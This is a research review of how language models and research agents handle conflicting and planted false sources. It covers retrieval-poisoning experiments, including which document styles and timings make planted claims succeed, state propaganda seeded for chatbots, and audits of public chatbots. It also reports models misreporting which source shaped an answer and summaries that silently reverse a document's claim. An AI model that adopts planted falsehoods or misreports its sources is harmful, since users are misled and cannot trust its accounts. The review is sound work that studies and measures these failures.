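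Overall, Gemini responded appropriately to 68.3% of the queries, although the search results supported 96.2% of its factual sentences. A question about the television series *Prison Break* shows how a response can be supported by its sources and still be inappropriate. One page correctly dated the start of the fifth season to 4 April 2017, and another gave 30 May, the date of the last episode. In one response, a model reported both dates, each with a citation. The sources supported every sentence, and the response included the correct date, but a reader would not have known which date to believe.

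Only five of Cattan and colleagues' 458 queries turned up misinformation. They think it is rare among the top ten results because search engines demote unreliable pages. They picked queries that were likely to produce conflicts, so their figures don't show how common misinformation is in ordinary searches. Five cases are also too few to measure how well a model handles misinformation, which helps explain why most researchers plant false documents instead of waiting to find them.

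The models had trouble identifying the kind of conflict they were given. When the prompt included the experts' classification of the conflict, Gemini's success rate rose from 68.3% to 89.3%. But without the thinking mode, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly predicted that classification for only 65.3% of queries, the best result among the five models tested on this task.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) deliberately added false information to the source documents. Their dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 questions that combine several problems. For example, a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth comes with documents about two people of that name, a basketball player born in 1963 and a professor born in 1956. A third document gives a false year, 1998, and a fourth may be irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every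 valid answer and no false one.

With all the documents in a single prompt, Llama 3.3 70B met this standard on 32.6% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini on 25.0% and Qwen2.5-72B on 20.6%. The standard is strict, because an answer fails if it leaves out the professor or if it repeats 1998. But false documents also lowered scores when Wang and colleagues varied them alone. On 200 questions with two valid answers and one document supporting each answer, Llama's score fell by 46% as they increased the number of false documents to three.

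They also compared the models with and without documents on a separate set of 1,000 questions, where some documents contained a false answer. GPT-4o-mini answered 31% correctly from parametric knowledge alone and 21% with the documents, so retrieval made it less accurate. Retrieval made the other two models more accurate, though only slightly for Llama.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. *ConflictScore* (2026) tested somewhat newer ones, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B, by having them write three-paragraph reports from passages that disagreed. Changing the prompt did little to make them acknowledge the conflict. The test covered only 100 cases, and it asked for a report on the general subject instead of the disputed question, so a report could legitimately have left the dispute out. The paper calls these results "suggestive rather than conclusive".

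### What tips the balance

Two of the three Alder sentences that give 1838 are copies, so a careful historian would count all three as one source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether language models do anything similar.

In one study, thirteen open-weight models chose between two conflicting values, such as two birth dates, each in a small table with a named source. The people, buildings and companies were invented, so the models could not rely on parametric knowledge. Most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All thirteen favoured a value with a named source over one without.

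Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against social media sources in three ways, and measured how far each change moved the models' probabilities from the one-against-one case:

- Two users each posted the same table. The probabilities moved by 34 percentage points on average, and every model now favoured social media.
- One user posted the same table twice. The shift was 30 points, and again every model switched.
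- Two users appeared as joint sources above a single table. The shift was only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government.

The models responded mainly to repeated text. A second copy from the same source had nearly as much effect as one from a new, independent source. Adding an independent source without repeating the text made little difference. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore "simple repetition" weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

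This is a problem for Alder College, where the two copies would probably have a lot of influence. However, the experiment used multiple-choice questions and did not let the models reason before answering, so a model that worked through the evidence step by step might do better.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a similar but less clear-cut effect with real web pages. Naphade asked four models contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and showed them up to ten passages that opposed the answers they gave without sources. Paraphrases of a single passage reversed 70% to 77% of the answers, depending on the model, while separate passages reversed 63% to 68%.

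When separate passages did reverse an answer, however, fewer were needed, about 1.4 on average compared with 2.0 for paraphrases. Repetition was therefore not more persuasive than independent evidence in every respect. But a model that treated paraphrases as one source should have changed its answer much less often when given them.

The position of material also affects models, although it has nothing to do with whether a statement is true. Naphade found that the first documents in a list had the most influence. Zhou and colleagues moved a false statement around within the text and found that, on average, it misled models most often near the end. With the prompt to trust documents, it misled them on 37% of trivia questions when placed at the end, 31% at the beginning and 30% in the middle. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns the order of documents and the second concerns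 the position of a sentence within the evidence.

Naphade also found that larger models' probabilities tended to shift less when the models received documents, though the trend across ten models was loose. Llama-3.1-70B's probabilities moved by less than one percentage point on average, and those of a model with 8 billion parameters moved about ten times as much. Shifting less is an advantage only when the model's first answer is right, since a model that barely responds to documents will also keep giving an outdated answer.

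A model's explanation of which source determined its answer may be unreliable. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the passage whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each passage in turn to check. The model named the right passage for 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing, since each question had about nine passages.

### One false document in a long report

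A research agent can return to a doubtful point, so it has more chances to detect a falsehood than a model that answers in one step. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these extra chances keep falsehoods out of the final report.

Zhu and colleagues chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and generated documents that argued for it. One set of documents, for example, predicted that trusts would become the fastest-growing part of China's financial industry. They inserted these documents into the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models. They counted a failure only if the agent's report endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or rejected it.

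No report reached the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did with one. Further copies had little effect, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three documents. This differs from the results of Schuster and colleagues, perhaps because many of the planted claims were not directly contradicted in the search results and so did not need repetition to be accepted.

A document's appearance mattered more than its position in the search results, which had little effect. Documents styled as academic papers succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for social media posts making the same claim. Attributing the document to a prestigious institution instead of an obscure one raised the rate from 46.2% to 61.0%.

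Timing had the largest effect. When the agent received the false document before starting its research, 40.5% of the reports adopted the document's conclusion. When it received the document just before writing the report, 85.5% did. Later research seems to correct some falsehoods, but far from all.

Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's commercial Gemini Deep Research. They could not alter its search results, so they supplied the false documents as files while it searched the web as usual. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one false document and 54% with three. When the three documents came from low-authority institutions, the rate was 8%. Uploading a file may imply that it is worth using, so these rates might be lower for pages the agent finds itself.

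The models behind the agents could identify the same falsehoods when that was their only task. While preparing the documents, Zhu and colleagues had five models with web search check each one, and kept only those that all five classified as misleading. Three of the five were the models that later powered DeerFlow and WebThinker. This selection guaranteed the checkers a perfect record, so we can't infer much from it about how well they would do on other falsehoods. But the check shows that an agent can endorse a claim that its underlying model would reject when checking it separately.

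### Chatbots on the open web

In these experiments, researchers wrote most of the falsehoods and chose what the models would read. Audits of public chatbots use claims that are in circulation and let the chatbot find its own sources.

The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates the reliability of news sites, on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral question and a leading question that assumed the narrative was true for each. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

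About three-quarters of the answers debunked the narrative. All six chatbots rejected the premise of a leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's debunked most of the narratives, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

NPR compared these results with ordinary search links, which few audits do. A page of links failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The chatbots left falsehoods completely unchallenged less often than the links did, while the AI summaries did so more often. The chatbots' advantage would presumably be larger for someone who reads only the top link.

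A Google spokesperson objected that many of the "so-called 'failed' responses" offered useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The first objection has some merit, because NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR classed answers that did only some of this as muddled and counted them as failures.

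One of Meta AI's answers shows why NPR was so strict. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a fake video in the magazine's name. Meta AI mentioned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.

Google's second objection is correct but irrelevant to the study of false sources. The audit estimates how chatbots handle this kind of propaganda, so it does not show that a quarter of all chatbot answers are unreliable.

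NewsGuard's own audits produced more alarming figures. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the share of answers from ten leading chatbots that contained false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over the same period, the chatbots gained web search. Most had refused many questions about news and politics in 2024, but in 2025 the chatbots answered every prompt.

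Refusals make the increase hard to interpret. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* sorts responses into debunks, non-responses and misinformation. A chatbot that declines everything gets a misinformation score of zero, so some of the rise could come from chatbots that gave wrong answers where they had previously given none. Those answers still harm users, but they don't mean the models became worse at recognizing falsehoods.

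Each chatbot's score is based on only 30 prompts, three for each of ten false claims. Gemini's rise from 7% to 17% therefore means an increase from two bad answers to five. Inflection's chatbot had the highest rate, 57%, or 17 bad answers.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells reliability ratings and offers AI companies a data product for blocking false claims. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how it scores. One of the three prompts for each claim comes from a "malign actor" trying to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, and an answer that repeats a claim with only a warning counts as misinformation. NPR did not use malign prompts, so its 2026 result is not evidence of an improvement on the 35% from 2025.

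From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims the reporters were about to debunk, then asked again after publishing their articles. In August 2026, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. It did not say how many questions it had asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

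Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. For example, three models said that an AI-generated photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane was real. Failing to recognize a fake image is a different weakness from copying false text, but at least one error was of the second kind. A Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, citing fake news articles as evidence.

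Google replied that the test used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them later. OpenAI also raised the use of a developer channel. The objection about outdated models is fair for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which date from 2025, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was newer and made several of the errors. Google's retest also came after Full Fact had published its articles, which the models could then find.

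### Deliberate seeding or a shortage of reliable pages?

Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat propaganda. Sadeghi (2025), who edits NewsGuard's coverage of AI and foreign influence, argues in *AI and Data Voids* that governments are planting it for chatbots to find. Her main example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites run from Moscow that publish tens of thousands of articles a week and seem to be aimed more at search engines and AI models than at human readers. When NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on the network's claims in March 2025, the chatbots repeated them as fact a third of the time and often cited the network's articles.

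There is also evidence of intent to influence AI. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, the propagandist John Mark Dougan said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

The other explanation puts more weight on the lack of reliable sources. Microsoft researchers coined the term "data void" for a topic on which little or no good information exists. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find only false claims, whether or not anyone wrote them with AI in mind. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones sparse.

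These accounts overlap, and Sadeghi accepts that seeding works best where coverage is thin, but they imply different remedies. If seeding is the main problem, AI companies should identify the networks and block them. If the main problem is a shortage of accurate pages, somebody has to publish some, because blocking one false page will often just bring up another.

Several observations support the shortage explanation. Reporters had covered the Bucha massacre extensively in many languages, and every chatbot that NewsGuard asked about it, except DeepSeek, correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity despite Russia's denials. DeepSeek repeated the Chinese government's position. Several chatbots also repeated a false story that a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Hansen did not exist, so there was no earlier coverage of him to find. Chatbots were also especially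 likely to cite the Pravda network in languages with little reliable content, such as Finnish and Danish.

NPR's audit also fits this pattern. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results linked to them. If the seeding had been especially effective on AI, the rate would probably have been higher. This comparison can't detect propaganda that a model absorbed in training, because it would leave no citation.

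After an attempt to block Pravda sites, some chatbots had stopped citing them by May 2025, but they still repeated the same narratives and cited other unreliable sites instead. Sadeghi's explanation is that the false narratives had already spread too widely to filter out. A shortage of accurate pages would produce the same result, so the cause is unclear.

Publishing an accurate page often helped. Full Fact found that all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer once its article was online. Grok and a Gemini model also corrected their answers on other claims using its articles. But two Gemini models went on describing a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. Full Fact did not compare these claims with ones that had no article, and other outlets may have published corrections at the same time. Still, the articles probably caused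 some of the improvement, given the timing and the citations.

The laboratory results suggest that each explanation is right about different cases. When a true and a false version compete, as in the tests by Schuster and colleagues, extra copies of the false one can lead a model to accept it, which gives an advantage to a network that publishes thousands of articles. When no true version is available, a single false document may be enough, as Zhu and colleagues found. This can easily happen with an obscure subject, even without propaganda. If a search about Alder College missed the two sentences from 1836, the only account left would be one alumnus's mistaken memory.

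## Why does adding fact verification change the task?

If every document in the corpus wrongly gives 1838 as Alder College's founding year, a system that writes 1838 matches its corpus but misinforms its reader. Whether it has succeeded depends on whether its designers chose faithfulness to the corpus or factual accuracy as the objective.

| | Write what the corpus supports | Write what is true |
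|---|---|---|
| A claim passes if | it follows from the corpus | it agrees with the world |
| Evidence to consult | the corpus | the corpus and anything else that bears on the claim |
| If documents disagree | report the conflict or attribute each version | work out which is right, if possible |
| If the corpus is wrong | repeat the error | depart from the corpus |
| Labels in a test set | supported or unsupported | true or false |

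The two objectives produce the same text whenever the corpus is accurate. Adding fact verification means adopting the second objective, which requires several things a rewriting system normally lacks.

### What the second objective requires

The most obvious new requirement is evidence from outside the corpus. Suppose the corpus has only one sentence about when Alder College was founded, "Alder College was founded in 1838," but the college's charter dates from 1836. Rereading the sentence would not expose the mistake, because it is clear and nothing else in the corpus contradicts it. Somebody has to find the charter, or a page that cites it.

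Once the charter turns up, the system has two dates and needs a rule for choosing between them. Picking the sentence that best matches the question, as ModQGA does, would still favour 1838. A majority vote would also favour 1838, because of the two copies.

The system must also be allowed to depart from its source, which designers often explicitly forbid. West and colleagues require a sentence that continues a Wikipedia article to be coherent, fit the article's facts, match its style, and use only information from the source document. They tolerate some lapses in the first three but none in the last. A fact-checker added to such a system could not replace 1838 with a date from elsewhere without breaking that last rule. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.6 adopted planted answers less than half as often when the prompt allowed it to override the documents.

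Finally, researchers need test sets labeled for truth, which is harder to label than support. Logan and colleagues' annotators could decide whether the evidence supported a sentence by reading the two together. Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truth or Mirage?* that most test sets for checking generated text assume the necessary source is always available.

Their own collection, LLM-Oasis, was built without that assumption. They had GPT-4 extract the claims from a Wikipedia passage, falsify one of them, and write a true and a false version of the passage. For example, GPT-4 changed the claim that Brazil contains 60% of the Amazon rainforest to a claim that most of the forest is in Peru. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could tell true texts from false ones with at most 60% accuracy without evidence, and 68% when it could retrieve some.

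LLM-Oasis labels a text "true" if it agrees with Wikipedia, so any mistakes in Wikipedia carry over into the labels. Scirè and colleagues also told GPT-4 not to alter dates, numbers or names, so the collection doesn't test for errors like 1838.

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) more carefully labelled FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions that models answer from parametric knowledge. Three people checked each answer against the web. An answer counted as inaccurate if the topic was disputed, and the researchers corrected or discarded any question with an inaccurate answer. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes cases in which a checker would have to choose between conflicting sources, probably including a question like the one about Alder's founding date.

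### When the document should win

Strict grounding, the rule that a system may state only what its documents support, makes sense when no outside source would be more reliable. For example, a web search won't help a system summarize a company's unpublished sales figures. Similarly, a novelist's notes are the only authority on the history of a country the novelist invented. Models seem to handle fiction well. In a 2026 experiment by Kochelka and colleagues, texts generated from lists of facts about made-up people and places scored 4.46 out of 5 for faithfulness, almost as high as texts based on true lists.

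In other cases, the reader wants to know what the document claims, whether or not it is right. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that extracts clinical notes. It should preserve the symptoms a patient reports even if they conflict with medical knowledge. A doctor who received a corrected version would not know what the patient had said.

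New documents are a third case, and following them usually makes the text accurate as well. Logan and colleagues use the example of Tom Kristensson, a Swedish rally driver who won a junior world championship in 2020. A model trained before then would leave his article out of date if it relied on its memory instead of the evidence. Logan and colleagues' rule that evidence overrides memory does harm only when the evidence is less accurate than the memory.

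A model's memory is also hard to inspect. West and colleagues show GPT-3, a 2020 model, continuing an article about the Indianapolis 500 without a source document. It wrote that the 1915 race was the first to cover more than 500 miles, which is impossible for a 500-mile race. When a system works from a document, an editor can at least look up where a statement came from.

Zahraei and colleagues show that a model may misreport a claim it disagrees with, even when nobody has asked it to correct the source. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which the models would agree with in one version and disagree with in the other. Each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study. When asked for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully for 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of those it disagreed with.

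On sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude's most common failure was to refuse, which a reader would at least notice. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reported the opposite of what the document claimed in 46.9% of its summaries on these subjects, up from 6.2% before that training, without indicating that it had changed the claim. A reader of such a summary might learn the truth about a medicine but be misled about what the study found.

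This seems to conflict with Kochelka and colleagues' finding that models repeat false facts almost intact. The results probably differ because Zahraei and colleagues mostly chose claims on which the models had strong priors. On historical, political and scientific questions without a settled answer, every model they tested summarized at least 86.6% of the opposing documents faithfully. A wrong founding date for an obscure college is much more like the Czech and Slovak facts that Kochelka and colleagues used. So we can't rely on models overriding their sources to correct such errors, and that tendency may be a problem when someone only wants a summary.

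### When truth should win

The case for truth is strongest for public reference text. Someone who looks up Alder in a college guide wants accurate information about it, and would not excuse a wrong date because it came from a corpus they have never seen. Other writers may also copy the date, as two already have in the Alder corpus, which makes it look better supported than it is.

If the corpus is small and fixed, it is reasonable for an editor to remove the bad documents beforehand and let a strictly grounded system follow the rest. This doesn't work for a research agent that collects its documents from the web during the run, because nobody sees them before the agent writes.

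Both sides can accept a sentence that names its source. For example, "An alumnus wrote in 1974 that Alder was probably founded in 1838" is both faithful to the corpus and true. Zahraei and colleagues also count a summary as faithful if it reports a claim as written and adds a clearly separate disclaimer. The two sides disagree about what a system may assert without naming a source.

### A blank with nothing safe to put in it

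Text fact transfer makes attribution difficult because the system has to keep the original wording. Balepur and colleagues interpret this requirement strictly. When GPT-3.5 wrote that Nelson Mandela "was a member of" the ANC, they counted it as a style failure because the original sentence about Stalin used "belongs to". They acknowledge that some uses, such as adapting teaching materials to a new subject, may need looser wording.

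The output must also be as specific as the original, so only a year can replace a year. If a checker rejects 1838 but finds no evidence good enough to confirm 1836, the sentence still has a blank where "1901" was, and any year the system could put there is either wrong or unconfirmed.

Every cautious way out costs something in style. Balepur and colleagues measure style partly with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that an output shares with a reference text. In its usual form, the score is:

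$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2 \times \text{words shared}}{\text{words in output} + \text{words in reference}}$$

If the reference is "Alder College is a private institution founded in 1836", five possible outputs score as follows.

| Output | Accurate? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Alder College is a private institution founded in 1836." | Yes | 1.00 |
| "Alder College is a private institution founded in 1838." | No | 0.89 |
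| "Alder College is a private institution founded in the 1830s." | Yes, but less specific | 0.84 |
| "Alder College is a private institution." | Yes, but incomplete | 0.80 |
| "Alder College is a private institution whose founding date is disputed." | Yes, given the sources | 0.60 |

The sentence with the false date scores higher than all three cautious sentences. Tuning a system to maximize this score would teach it to guess, because a wrong year loses fewer points than admitting doubt. Balepur and colleagues also used measures of factual accuracy, which would penalize 1838, but those would not restore the style points that the cautious sentences lost. A system with a fact-checker needs a new agreement about how much wording and detail it may give up for accuracy.

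### Benchmarks that reward the wrong date

Tests of grounding pursue the first objective, and a system that corrected its sources could lose marks on them.

The clearest example is in *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam et al., 2024). One of its three tasks pairs about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren with passages, written by a language model, that give fabricated evidence for a wrong answer. A passage might argue that wood is magnetic. The prompt tells the model being tested to answer "using only the information provided in the context", and an answer counts as correct if it includes the false answer that the passage supports.

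Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the school science questions correctly. With the false passages, it gave the planted answer 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues treat this as a serious failure of faithfulness, since people could find the planted answer in the passage 95% of the time. But a model with a perfect faithfulness score would have answered about a thousand questions wrong.

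*HalluLens* (2025), a collection of tests for hallucination, describes FaithEval as especially demanding because developers mostly train models to be accurate about the world, while the test requires answers that agree with the passage even if they are false. GPT-4o's low score of 47.5% still shows that it often didn't follow an explicit instruction to use only the passage, but it doesn't measure how reliable the model was.

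The other two FaithEval tasks fit better with fact verification. In one, the passage lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In the other, two passages disagree and the model should reply "conflict". *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of language models, uses only these two tasks, a total of 3,900 questions, and relates them to legal work, where case files can be incomplete or contradictory. But the conflict task only requires the model to notice that the passages disagree, not to find out which one is right.

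Asking a model to watch for conflicts can also lower its accuracy on passages that contain none. When Ming and colleagues gave the instruction about conflicts with such passages, average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but any system that checks for conflicts will sometimes report one that doesn't exist.

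FACTS Grounding, from Google, is less extreme because it uses ordinary web documents and does not plant false ones. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 1,719 requests, each paired with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. A model must not use outside knowledge, even where it conflicts with the document. A response fails if it contains even one informative claim that the document and request do not support.

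Under this rule, a response that copied 1838 from a document would pass, but one that corrected the date to 1836 would fail, as would one that reported 1838 and then added the right date from elsewhere. Being vague would not help, because the judges also reject responses that do not properly answer the request. Jacovi and colleagues added that condition to stop models from earning high scores with safe but empty answers, such as saying that a company's revenue fell because it "faced challenges". The condition is sensible, but it penalizes a system that leaves out a doubtful date when the user asked for one.

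Cheng and colleagues released the second version in December 2025. The documents and requests are the same, but the judges are now Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and the test's score is averaged with those of three others. Two of those three measure whether short answers are true, one when the model answers from parametric knowledge and the other when it uses web search. The table gives results for three models, each about a year old.

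| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro was much better than its predecessor at giving true answers and somewhat worse at staying within a document. The scores don't show how many of the failed responses contained true corrections and how many contained inventions, so they can't establish that a model with more knowledge is more inclined to use it against its instructions. The overall score hides the difference further because it averages adherence to a document and accuracy about the world as if they were parts of one quality.

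The judges are also far from perfect. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. People rated 79% of the responses as grounded, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them more often while catching no ungrounded responses. Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to identifying grounded and ungrounded responses.

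A judge's assessment of what is true can also affect its faithfulness ratings. In the experiment by Kochelka and colleagues, the judge model Kimi K3 rated faithfulness higher than human raters did, by 0.35 points for texts based on true lists but only 0.16 for texts based on false ones. This 0.19-point difference is about four times the gap between Kimi K3's own faithfulness ratings for the two kinds of text. Researchers who want to measure faithfulness and truth separately therefore have to check that their judges keep them separate.

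### How much an imperfect checker helps

This invented example illustrates what fact verification could achieve. Suppose a system extracts 100 claims from its corpus, 10 of them false. A checker catches 70% of the false claims (7) and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones (9).

The checker flags 16 claims, of which 7 are false and 9 are true. It passes the other 84, of which 3 are false, so the share of false claims falls from 10% to 3.6%.

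That sounds like a big improvement, but readers see whole texts. If a text contains *n* claims and each has a probability *p* of being false, the chance that at least one is false is:

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

By this calculation, a text of 20 claims has an 88% chance of containing at least one falsehood without the checker and a 52% chance with it, even though the checker removes most falsehoods.

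The calculation so far assumes that the checker's evidence is independent of the corpus's mistakes. Suppose instead that the pages it finds repeat half of the falsehoods, as can easily happen when websites copy one another. The checker then passes those 5 false claims and catches 70% of the other 5, or 3.5 on average. It still flags 9 true claims, so 87.5 claims pass, and 6.5 of them are false.

| | No check | Check with independent evidence | Check with evidence that repeats half the falsehoods |
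|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged, out of 100 | 0 | 16 | 12.5 |
| False share of the claims that pass | 10% | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| Average false claims in a 20-claim text | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Chance of at least one error in the text | 88% | 52% | 79% |

With the contaminated evidence, the checker flags nearly as many claims as before but helps much less. Someone who saw only the number of flags might not notice.

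The last row of the table is also based on the assumption that errors are independent, meaning that one false claim in a text doesn't make another more likely. Real errors tend to cluster, because one bad page can supply several claims to the same text. If the 3.6% of claims that are false were concentrated in as few texts as possible, 3.6% of texts would be entirely false and the rest would contain no false claims. If they were spread across as many texts as possible, 71% of texts would contain one. The average is 0.7 false claims per text in both cases, so it is the safer figure to rely on.

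In text fact transfer, the original text determines which facts are needed, so the system can't replace a flagged claim with a different one that passed, as a system that writes freely could. With independent evidence, a text with 20 blanks would have 3.2 flagged on average, and 1.8 of those would have held true claims. If the flags are independent of one another, about 97% of texts would have at least one and would need a decision about what to do with a doubtful fact.

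The balance also depends on how much misinformation the corpus contains. If only 1 claim in 100 were false, the same checker would flag about 14 true claims for every false one it caught. With a corpus as clean as the one Balepur and colleagues assumed, this checker would mostly interfere with correct sentences.

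## What can a checker catch by comparing the text with its own sources?

A consistency check compares the claims in a generated text with the documents the system used to write it. The check takes little effort because the evidence is already available, and it can find many of the errors the system introduces while writing.

Such errors are still common. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which tests how well models summarize a given document. In the leaderboard's October 2026 results, hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

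### From a text to a score

A typical check starts by splitting the text into claims. "Alder College is a private institution founded in 1838" becomes "Alder College is a private institution" and "Alder College was founded in 1838", so that a wrong date does not affect the verdict on the other claim. Each claim has to make sense alone, but models sometimes produce claims that don't. Scirè and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid pronouns when it split a passage about the Amazon rainforest, but one claim in their example still begins "It is a moist broadleaf forest". A checker that received only this claim could not identify the forest.

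The checker then pairs each claim with passages that might support it. It can use the whole document if the source is short, but long or numerous documents usually require a search. In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked models to trace sentences back to their sources and describe how each sentence used them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, scored 9.6 out of 100 when it worked from the full documents and 51.2 when search programs had first picked out candidate sentences. If the checker misses the right passage, it will reject a claim that the corpus supports.

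Next, an NLI model or a general language model scores how well each passage supports the claim, often from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark. Finally, the checker needs one rule to combine the scores from several passages into a verdict on a claim, and another to combine several claims into a verdict on the text.

### FactCC, FActScore and MiniCheck

Kryściński and colleagues published FactCC, an early checker for news summaries, in 2020. They created training examples automatically, for instance by negating sentences from the articles or swapping the names and numbers in them. FactCC classified each summary sentence as consistent or inconsistent with its article.

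One verdict per sentence is crude, since a sentence can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in short biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. They split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and calculated:

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{atomic facts that the knowledge source supports}}{\text{all atomic facts in the text}}$$

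People scored biographies of 183 subjects against Wikipedia. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT wrote from parametric knowledge, so Wikipedia was outside evidence in its case, but the method is the same when the knowledge source is the corpus the system wrote from.

Automating this took many calls to a model. A biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the model that wrote it, and comparing each fact with five passages meant 130 to 205 checks. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained small models to run these checks more cheaply. For part of the training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which a reader had to combine two sentences to confirm each fact in a claim. It then wrote versions that left out one of those sentences and so no longer supported the claim. Training on these documents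 taught the models to check every detail and to combine information from different places.

Tang and colleagues also assembled LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported claims accepted}}{\text{all supported claims}} + \frac{\text{unsupported claims rejected}}{\text{all unsupported claims}}\right)$$

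"MiniCheck: Efficient Fact-Checking of LLMs on Grounding Documents" tests how well models can tell whether a source document supports a claim. Its best model, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7%, and GPT-4 scored 75.3%, where guessing would score 50%. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

Splitting sentences was unnecessary for accuracy. It raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points, lowered the small model's by 1.4, and required two to four times as many checks. It still helps an editor see which part of a sentence is wrong.

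MiniCheck also did well on the older biography claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that MiniCheck was 83.1% accurate on about 3,000 of these claims, compared with 84.3% for GPT-4o.

### The checkers of 2025 and 2026

LLM-AggreFact is now a public leaderboard with 11 datasets. Most of the 2025 checkers on it came from training models on new data. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes two of them, FactCG, which was trained on generated examples that require several steps of reasoning, and ClearCheck, which was trained on a mixture of tasks. In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. The table compares a larger version of MiniCheck, whose score comes from *HalluGuard* (2025), with the leaders that Hobbs and Hinson list for November 2026.

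| Checker | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | Small specialized model | 77.4% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Decision model | 78.7% |
| Clef | Decision model | 79.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | Combination of three models | 79.5% |

Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they ran the test only once, on a frozen version, and released its verdict on every claim. The margin of error is about one point in either direction, so the leading systems are practically tied. They are only about two points ahead of MiniCheck-7B. On one dataset of answers to experts' questions, the leaders score between 59% and 61%, not far above guessing.

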